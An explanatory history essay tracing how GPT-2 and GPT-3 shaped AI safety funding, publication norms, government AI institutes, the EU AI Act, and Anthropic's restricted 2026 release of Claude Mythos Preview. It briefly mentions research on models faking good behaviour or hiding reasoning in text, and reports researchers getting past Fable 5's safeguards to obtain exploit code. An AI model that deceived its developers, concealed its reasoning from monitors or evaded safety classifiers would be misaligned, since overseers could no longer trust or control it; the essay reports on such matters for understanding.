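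GPT-3 was most relevant to the estimates based on neural networks, especially the one with short waits. It was evidence that a model could learn a surprising range of tasks just from predicting text, and a recent example of what a large training run required. It did not affect the figures for the brain and for evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought people could learn little about AI from the biological figures, because machines need not use computing power the way brains or evolution did.

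Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with getting scaling right and predicting the AI boom, but finds her predicted date no longer plausible. Most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

The forecast is poor evidence that GPT-3 made funders expect AI soon, because its central date was three decades away. In late 2021, two Open Philanthropy staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, wrote only that AI might plausibly do most productive work "later this century". Cotra's work did give the foundation a way to take scaling seriously. The introduction to AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, points out that anyone who wants to influence powerful AI needs some idea of when it might appear. But the fact that the foundation studied the question does not show whether it came to expect powerful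 AI sooner.

### Grants for work on language models

The change in what funders wanted researchers to study is much better documented. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed that safety researchers practise on systems that already knew more than some of the people using them. Its main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from so much writing about illness that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could. But it was trained to continue text, so it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

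Cotra wanted researchers to work out how to get good medical advice from GPT-3. Doctors could train it on good answers, but this would not help with a future system that knew more than any doctor. She therefore suggested an experiment called "sandwiching", in which the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. The less knowledgeable group trains the model without the experts' help, perhaps using other tools, including other models, to judge its answers. The experts then check whether the result is as good as if they had judged the answers themselves. If the method works in medicine and several other fields, it might still work when no one knows enough to check the model's answers.

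Cotra wrote that this kind of work had hardly been possible before about 2019, because researchers did not have access to models that outperformed people at tasks without a clear score. Chess and Go programs had been better than people for years by then, but success in those games is easy to measure. Most plans for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, dated from before then.

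Her readers on the forum LessWrong raised serious objections. One compared sandwiching to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but such pairs have struggled for centuries to produce what an owner with legal training would write. Others worried that a model might behave well during training and later act against its developers. Cotra conceded that her proposal was not designed to catch this, but thought researchers would probably see minor cases first and could study those.

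She also considered whether such research would speed up AI by showing investors how useful the models could be. She was less worried about this than many of her colleagues, but admitted that an exciting demonstration was more likely than an essay to attract money.

Cotra was writing for herself, and said that her employer was uncertain whether to make this work a priority and was not seeking applications. Later in 2021 it did seek them. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million each for projects of up to two years on neural networks, in four areas:

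- measuring and forecasting risks
- improving human feedback
- interpretability, which is the study of how networks work inside
- making models truthful and honest

It suggested GPT-2 and GPT-J as models that applicants could download, and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger ones.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $14,459,002 in resulting grants. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $16,604,737, probably because it includes additional recipients. Fourteen of the 24 recipients that Open Philanthropy named were working on human feedback or truthfulness, the two areas where it most expected people to use language models. One was Sam Bowman, who had criticised OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

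These were small sums compared with what companies were spending, but they brought safety funding to researchers at universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on a similar programme covering 21 research areas. Several of these were specifically about language models, including whether a model fakes good behaviour and whether it hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

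### The founding of Anthropic

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021), a new company, announced that it had raised $124 million from investors, more than eight times the amount Open Philanthropy reported a year later for its language-model grants. Anthropic's leaders were Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, formerly its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them.

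The founders described Anthropic as an AI safety and research company that would build large systems and make them "steerable, interpretable, and robust". They listed GPT-3 and research on scaling among their team's earlier work. Their plan depended on the belief that the most important safety problems would appear in large models, so a laboratory had to train such models to study them. GPT-3 was a reason to believe this. The announcement based the company's purpose on research, not on the public arguments over OpenAI's releases.

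Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led the investment. Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a foundation), and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Critics usually say that a company like Anthropic adds another competitor to the race it warns about. Cotra's readers had raised a similar concern about her much smaller proposal, arguing that safety researchers who work on the largest models may end up closer to general AI than ordinary commercial researchers. Timnit Gebru made a different objection in a 2022 Wired article, arguing that wealthy effective altruists were paying for systems they said might be catastrophic. Anthropic's answer depends on whether it can learn things about safety from large models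 that outsiders cannot learn from smaller or older ones. Investors in its first funding round bet that it could, before there was much evidence either way.

### How much funders gave

Estimates of total funding use different definitions, and none covers every year consistently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the field spent about $9 million in 2017. Its own total for the major funds rises by about $13 million a year on average from 2014 to 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what 11 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

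| Year | Approximate amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | AI safety spending as a whole |
| 2022 | $32 million | The FTX Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | $80 million | The three largest regular funds |
| 2025 | $550 million | The funders in the bulletin |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | The same funders' expected giving |

The last three figures are sums of the separate funders' amounts. They count some money twice, because large funds give to smaller ones. A single year's total can also be misleading, since a five-year grant is often counted entirely in its first year.

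Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accounts for most of the recent increase. It gave about $46 million in 2023 and $400 million in 2025, and the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion. The 2023 and 2025 counts define AI safety differently, so the real growth may be smaller. Giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, grew much less, from about $30 million in 2023 to about $34 million in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*.

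Companies' spending on their own safety research is harder to measure. The overview estimates that safety teams at four AI companies cost about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million, counting only the staff it considers safety researchers. Adding all of Anthropic's investment to the totals would overstate safety funding, because much of that money paid for training models.

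### Whether the reactions caused the growth

The models' abilities explain the new research topics better than the public reaction does. Cotra said that recent models' abilities had made her proposal possible. Open Philanthropy was worried about systems that deceive the people training them or pursue the wrong goals in new situations, and none of its four areas in 2021 was about fake news, spam or impersonation, which were the press's main worries. If newspaper coverage had guided the programme, it would probably have included some work on detecting synthetic text.

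The specialist blogs are more likely to have had some influence. Open Philanthropy's staff published on the same forums as the bloggers and asked for comments there, and Alexander later reviewed Cotra's forecast at length. But Cotra could also talk to the researchers directly. She thanked Jared Kaplan, lead author of the scaling study that Gwern relied on, for comments on her 2021 proposal. Funders who could ask Kaplan and read the GPT-3 paper themselves did not need a blog to learn about scaling. The essays probably made the idea easier to discuss, but no grant discussed here can be traced to one of them.

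The dispute over releases did affect the research indirectly. Open Philanthropy suggested models that applicants could download, naming GPT-2, which OpenAI had eventually published, and GPT-J, which EleutherAI had built because OpenAI withheld GPT-3. The grants would have been much less useful to researchers who needed to look inside a model if every laboratory had kept its weights private.

Donors' wealth explains the amounts given better than GPT-3 does, though GPT-3 may have influenced what the donors chose to support. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, far more than the field had ever spent in a year, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and soon awarded $5 million to Ought, a non-profit that was using GPT-3 to build a research assistant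 called Elicit. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the fund's later donations.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after Cotra's proposal, the 2021 request and Anthropic's first two rounds of investment, so it can't explain them. It is a much better explanation for the funding that followed. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and OpenAI offered $10 million in safety grants that December. Most of the growth in philanthropic funding also came after 2022.

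The AI boom has since raised new concern about AI and created new donors. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 by the bulletin's count, but the bulletin projects that it will give about $250 million in 2026.

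## Conference rules and government attention after GPT-2

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to discuss whether laboratories should review their research for possible harm before publishing it. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019) that the decision to withhold GPT-2 had inspired the event. The dinner is therefore one of the few clear effects of the announcement outside OpenAI.

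### The Partnership on AI's project

The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough, such as a system that generated video, found software flaws or held conversations. They had to decide whether to publish it, given that it could help malicious users. The company could publish a paper, code, training data and the trained model.

They soon ran into the problems OpenAI had just faced. Another laboratory might publish something similar within months, so a review could probably delay a result but not suppress it. The delay would help only if somebody used it to prepare defences. News of the work might also leak and force the company to publish early. Many guests thought it was easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it.

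Leibowicz and colleagues also surveyed 20 AI researchers, who split into three groups. One wanted openness in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, its laboratories should follow common rules, whereas OpenAI had just made its own.

The Partnership worked on the subject for two more years. It held two workshops in May 2020 with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and a year later it published a white paper. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) cites the staged release of GPT-2 as a sign of growing interest in responsible publication, and makes six recommendations:

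- Researchers should report more about each project, including its purpose and the computing power it used.
- They should make a habit of discussing what their work might lead to.
- Research leaders should consider harmful consequences earlier in a project.
- They should also praise researchers who point out such consequences.
- Conferences and journals should take this discussion into account in peer review.
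- They should set up a separate review for risky papers.

These suggestions are sensible, but none specifies when a laboratory should withhold a model, the question OpenAI had raised. The Partnership had found too little agreement to answer it. Some researchers it consulted thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The recommendations were also voluntary. Conferences had more leverage, because researchers need conferences to accept their papers.

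### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), the statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate but could not reject a paper for that reason alone.

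Reviewers could separately flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept went to a pool of ethics advisers. Only 13 of more than 9,400 submissions reached the advisers. The organisers rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

Most authors wrote little. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 accepted papers and found that the average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just "Not applicable". A quarter of theoretical papers opted out, compared with only 2 per cent of papers on applications.

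Authors also tended to emphasise benefits over harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude measure, because an author can describe a medical use without calling it good. The paper's word counts also suggest that most authors were not mainly worried about deliberate misuse, which was OpenAI's main concern about GPT-2. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, compared with 113 for "malicious".

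OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had by far the longest statement. At 4,337 words, it was about 26 times the average length, and it covered misuse, bias and energy use in detail. OpenAI also named the authors who had worked on these subjects. It had spent the previous year arguing about misuse in public, so it probably had more material ready than most.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than three-quarters thought it had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said it was valuable to have to think about the subject. Respondents found the survey through email lists and social media, so people with strong opinions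 may be over-represented.

### Why conferences could not hold back a dangerous model

The GPT-3 paper is the clearest example of the rule's limits. OpenAI had delayed the paper for fear of speeding up the field, but NeurIPS gave it one of its Best Paper awards. Rejecting it would have withheld prestige but would not have stopped people from reading it, because OpenAI had put it online in May 2020, seven months before the conference met.

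Shevlane, who interviewed one of the organisers and read ethics reviews from the following year, gives several reasons why peer review is a poor way to control dangerous technology. The first is that rejection is too drastic to use often. A researcher who fears advanced AI might want to block the papers that advance it most, but those are often the ones a conference most wants to honour.

In practice, reviewers mostly asked authors to change the text of their papers. One paper submitted in 2021 described a way of identifying chess players from their style of play. The same approach might identify anonymous writers, so the organisers asked for more discussion of the risk. The authors kept the method the same but added a section arguing that it was better to study such methods first in a harmless setting like chess, and the conference accepted the paper.

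Another paper, about steering the text that language models write, drew complaints that it was too optimistic about the technology's benefits. An ethics reviewer wanted it to acknowledge how hard the risks were to reduce. The authors copied the reviewer's wording into the paper, and it was accepted. The added wording may have made readers more cautious, but it couldn't stop anyone from misusing the method.

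Authors also have a reason to avoid claims that a reviewer might dispute. In a paper submitted to ICLR, another large conference, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, which might escape human control. A reviewer said this lacked nuance and asked them to concentrate on their own paper. The authors deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

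The reviewer had a point, since few individual papers bring general intelligence noticeably closer. But this is also why reviewing papers one at a time misses large risks. Most papers at these conferences describe small improvements in method, and nobody can say where people will use them. Backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, became widely known through a 1986 paper that could hardly have included a useful statement about chatbots.

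Organisers of the 2021 conference would reply that they were trying to educate researchers rather than police them. By that standard, it matters little that they blocked so few papers. The statements may have made some authors more careful in choosing their next project, but nobody has measured this. Shevlane was not hostile to the idea, having co-written an unofficial guide to the statements in 2020.

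### From statements to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. On the new checklist, authors reported whether they had described the limits of their work, shared their code and discussed possible harm, among other things. They could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection.

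Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for another experiment instead. The ethics review grew from 22 reviewers to 105 and expanded beyond papers that were likely to be accepted. Ethics reviewers could only advise the conference's programme chairs, who made the final decisions and rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year.

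Other conferences on language and computer vision adopted versions of these rules. Thousands of researchers a year therefore have to consider the effects of their work, if only briefly, which they did not have to do before 2020.

The evidence that GPT-2 led to this change is weak. The idea came from a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht, who proposed in March 2018 that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss harms as well as benefits. That was almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The organiser whom Shevlane interviewed (pseudonym Taylor) said that a colleague had passed the proposal on to the people running the 2020 conference.

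Taylor also said that the ethics review was a response to papers at the 2019 conference. Critics called one paper transphobic because it described a program that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Critics on Twitter also attacked a paper about predicting the political leaning of news images. Taylor did not mention GPT-2. The dispute over GPT-2 may have made organisers more willing to act, because it had got the field talking about misuse. But Hecht's proposal and the 2019 papers are enough to explain what they did.

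### The meeting about GPT-3 in October 2020

While conferences were experimenting with rules for papers, OpenAI was looking for advice about its models. On 14 October 2020, its researchers discussed GPT-3 with academics from Stanford and other universities, including linguists, philosophers and political scientists. Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, without saying who made which remark.

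Participants widely agreed that the developers of the most advanced models should use their position to set norms for everyone else. They thought this was urgent because other groups might catch up within six to nine months. Catching up took longer, at least for models whose weights outsiders could examine, as Meta did not share a model of GPT-3's size until May 2022.

Participants were less enthusiastic about letting companies decide everything. Some thought OpenAI had no standing to choose, on society's behalf, which of a model's biases to remove. Another thought companies would make bad decisions about which jobs to automate. A company can set rules for access to its own model without deciding what counts as fair, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A filter for offensive text depends on somebody's view of what is offensive, and participants noted that such filters can silence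 the minorities they are supposed to protect.

Participants suggested giving universities more computing power so that academics could do research to guide companies' decisions. They also suggested laws requiring people to disclose when AI has written a text. They did not settle who should get access to GPT-3 or which tests would show that a model was safe. OpenAI helped organise the meeting, and two of the summary's four authors worked there at the time, which may help explain why the participants gave leading developers a large role.

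### A hearing on deepfakes

People who worked on AI policy liked OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 more than researchers did. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* describes their reactions as largely positive, even though many did not think GPT-2 itself was especially risky. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (October 2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof used the case to argue for such norms. Elected politicians were more interested in video than in text.

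On 13 June 2019 the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. Fake footage of Mark Zuckerberg had spread on Instagram the day before, as PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) reported. A crudely edited video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had also drawn millions of views on Facebook.

The transcript of the House Intelligence Committee hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) shows that synthetic text played a small part in the opening. The chairman, Adam Schiff, played clips of a cloned voice, a politician's face on an actor's body and portraits of people who did not exist. He mentioned text once when listing dangers, imagining a "troll farm" that used text generators to flood social media with false news, but did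 not name GPT-2. He and the committee's senior Republican, Devin Nunes, then asked mainly about social media companies' legal liability, political bias in content filters and how to respond to Russia.

Jack Clark was one of four witnesses. He did not name GPT-2 in his opening statement either, and said only that OpenAI was considering different ways to release its technology. He discussed the model at length in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), where he described the staged release and the research partnerships, and admitted that OpenAI had not known how to gather evidence about the threat or weigh it against the model's usefulness to science.

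Clark wanted social media companies to label content of unknown origin. He also wanted public education about AI and more money for detecting fakes. He did not ask Congress to restrict language models, and he thought it would be hard to control fake media by technical means without also holding back useful research. Before the hearing, he had asked others in AI for their views, and the 25 replies included warnings against regulating basic research.

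GPT-2 gave Clark a concrete example to describe to the committee. But OpenAI had been sending him to Congress since before it announced GPT-2, and politicians had other reasons to worry about fake media in the summer of 2019. Schiff gave more attention to the Pelosi video, which was made without AI, than to synthetic text.

### The proposal that governments measure AI

Clark also asked the government to measure what AI could do. OpenAI had made a similar request in its GPT-2 post. At the hearing, Clark said that officials could have been tracking the progress of fake media for years by reading research papers and code. He proposed that the government bring universities and companies together to agree on tests. He also wanted it to employ its own specialists to assess AI that mattered to national security, because officials cannot respond quickly to a technology they do not understand.

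This idea predates GPT-2. Clark had made measurement and forecasting one of the three main subjects of his *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) to a different House committee, ten months before the GPT-2 announcement. GPT-2 made the need easier to explain, because OpenAI had built a model and then had trouble saying how dangerous it was.

Clark continued to argue for measurement after leaving OpenAI. In August 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which proposed that governments build the capacity to continuously track AI's abilities and effects. In July 2023, by then at Anthropic, he told the United Nations Security Council that governments needed their own ways of testing powerful systems.

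In November 2023, Britain turned the AI taskforce it had announced that April into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, replacing "safety" with "security" in Britain and with "standards and innovation" in the United States. In 2026, the British institute tested, among other things, whether new models could break into simulated company networks without human help.

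The institutes do more than Clark asked for in 2019. He had mostly imagined officials following published research and agreeing on common tests, whereas the institutes examine particular models, sometimes before the public can use them. This is closer to what OpenAI's outside partners did with GPT-2, and it has a similar weakness, because early access depends largely on the companies' cooperation. The British institute can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release.

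The timing suggests that governments funded this work because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Clark had been making much the same case for five years, through the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but neither country had set up such an institute. His campaign may have influenced what governments built once they wanted to act, although by 2023 many other people were also calling for tests of advanced models.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

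The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nearly a year after OpenAI published GPT-3. The proposal would regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets credit. Most other uses would have few or no new obligations.

This approach suits a program built for one task, but GPT-3 could help sort job applications, write advertisements or continue a story. Under the proposal, a company that used it for hiring would have had to meet the strict requirements, while OpenAI would have had no special duties just for supplying the model. The customer might have been unable to comply, because it could not inspect GPT-3's weights or training data.

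The proposal also paid little attention to the dangers that OpenAI had described in 2019. It would have required people to label deepfake images, audio and video. Chatbots would have had to tell users that they were talking to a machine, but someone could have posted a fake news article written by GPT-3 without labeling it. Like the House committee, the Commission was thinking mainly about fake images, audio and video.

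European governments began to discuss general-purpose AI later in 2021. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a position that would have extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, so it cannot explain this change. GPT-3 and similar models probably contributed, since they were the obvious examples of one system with many uses. However, the Council's definition of general-purpose AI did not mention any specific model, and its list of typical functions, such as speech recognition and translation, would also have applied to much older technology.

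ChatGPT had a clearer effect on the rules that followed. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for separate obligations on developers of large models, including models that generate text. The final AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a chapter on general-purpose models that has applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also requires people who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

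The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. The Act exempts many openly released models from some of the paperwork, but not those that pose a systemic risk.

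## How laboratories announced risky models after GPT-2, up to Claude Mythos

Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Clark regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments and concluded that "strong claims demand strong evidence". He recalled that some people had seen the release as "weird marketing for a trinket". At Anthropic, he had since helped get the testing teams to publish better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview and published roughly 300 pages about it.

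### From a list of misuses to the system card

OpenAI was quieter about GPT-3 than about GPT-2, and Sam Altman played down the excitement that early users created. The company's writing about risk grew from a few lines in the GPT-2 announcement to a long discussion in the GPT-3 paper.

Developers now put much of this material in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the risks it found. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, system cards became standard practice, along with red teaming (having people attack a model before its release) and rewards for outsiders who find faults. In this account, the industry abandoned OpenAI's idea of gradual release and instead tested models, added safeguards and then released them.

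This is slightly oversimplified, since Google was still keeping its large language models private in early 2022. But by 2026 it was unusual for a company to announce a finished model and withhold it from the public.

System cards let critics argue about particular tests, which they could hardly do when OpenAI announced GPT-2. But the developer still writes the card, chooses most of the tests, and decides which results to publish.

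### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model but one especially good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explained that the same ability could help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing.

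The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, after Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's systems. It had not done such a check for any earlier model. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on managing dangerous abilities, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision was its own judgement, as OpenAI's had been in 2019.

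| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence published at the start | Hand-picked samples, benchmark scores and a short list of misuses | A 244-page system card, a separate risk report and a technical post about software flaws |
| Who could use the withheld model | Some journalists, then four research partners | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June |
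| Condition for wider release | None, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | Safeguards able to block the most dangerous output |
| Time until a public release | Almost nine months, for the same model | Nine weeks, for a similar model with safeguards |

### Evidence that outsiders could check

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check only a few, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) looked up a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic said the model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found a fix from March in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was about 27 years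 old.

That confirmed the flaw was real, but not how much help the model had needed to find it. Willison also quoted programmers who maintain widely used software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux project, who said that AI-written reports of security flaws had recently gone from obviously wrong to good. His remark suggests that Anthropic had not invented the problem, but he was talking about AI tools in general, so it does not show that Mythos Preview was exceptional.

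To show that Mythos Preview was exceptional, Anthropic compared it with the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known browser flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. OpenAI published no comparable figure in February 2019 for how much easier GPT-2 made it to produce convincing fake news.

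Anthropic also had an easier risk to test, because a company can attack a program on its own computers and see whether the attack works. Fake news does harm only if people see it, believe it and act on it, which is much harder to measure in a laboratory.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, objected that none of this was new. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 had exploited 87 per cent of the known flaws it was given, and Newport pointed out that Opus 4.6 could already find unknown ones. Zachary Lipton had similarly called GPT-2 an ordinary advance. Newport's examples are a good reason to doubt headlines calling Mythos unprecedented, but they do not settle whether Anthropic should have released it. A tool that often works is much more useful to an attacker than one that almost always fails, even if both have the same ability in principle.

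Anthropic was also fairly open about its own mistakes. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which considers whether the model might act against its developers' wishes, judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of care would not be good enough for much stronger models. It redacted some passages to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets and promised to show them to some outside reviewers, but most readers had to take part of the argument on trust.

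### What the delay was for

Anthropic's partners could use the delay in releasing Mythos Preview to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected other companies to build one within 6 to 12 months. EFF's objection to the GPT-2 delay, that there was no flaw to fix, therefore does not apply to Mythos Preview.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The harder work was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and getting them repaired, so a head start of a few months was useful but probably too short to finish that work.

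Anthropic chose who got that head start, much as OpenAI had chosen its research partners. It favoured organisations whose software many people depend on, which makes sense for security, but these included some of the world's richest companies. They were also potential customers, who would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated once their free credits ran out.

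Anthropic had said in April that it would not release such a model widely until it had better safeguards, and that it would test them on a weaker model first. This was a clearer condition than OpenAI had given for GPT-2. But Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work, and it would decide for itself when they were ready.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced on 2 June, but the statement that day gave readers a poor idea of how close a release was.

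Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology. When they flag one, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, by Anthropic's early count. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a way to defeat all the safeguards and did not find one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a brief test. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to its security partners.

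Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. However, Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, remained restricted, and ordinary users got a different model whose most dangerous abilities were blocked. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI eventually published the model it had been worried about, with no way to limit its use.

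### The government steps in

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

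Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that other public models could do the same, and that a rule this strict would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The government lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

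In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson asked why a company that considered its models so dangerous was fighting a government that wanted to restrict them. Anthropic answered that it did want governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Its complaint about procedure is reasonable, since the order had arrived on a Friday evening without a detailed explanation. But a company that tells officials its technology is dangerous cannot expect to control how they respond. OpenAI did not face this problem with GPT-2, because no government tried to stop its release.

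### How people used GPT-2 in the argument

When Fable 5 came out, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* called Anthropic's conduct a repeat of 2019. He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before moving to Anthropic. In his view, they had followed the same pattern of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and that the world had not ended.

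The absence of a disaster is weak evidence either way, because few people had access to Mythos Preview and its partners were repairing software. If the restriction worked, nothing dramatic should have happened. Marcus's argument about incentives was stronger. Anthropic benefited from the attention, and its sudden confidence in its safeguards suited its commercial interest in selling a new product.

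Thompson had some sympathy with this view but thought the cautious release was justified. He argued that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said about safety, and that this belief kept leading them to decisions that were good for business. If so, the company could profit from a warning without having made it up, though a sincere warning could still be wrong.

Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted this time. The Decoder compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2 and reached a similar conclusion. GPT-2 had written passable text, while Mythos Preview had found real flaws in software that people had been examining for decades.

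Many of these writers repeated "too dangerous to release", the phrase that journalists had attached to GPT-2 in 2019. Shibuya (2022), in *GPT-2*, put it in the headline, directly above a quotation of OpenAI's much milder wording. The Decoder quoted it as something OpenAI had declared, and Marcus used it as a name for the post.

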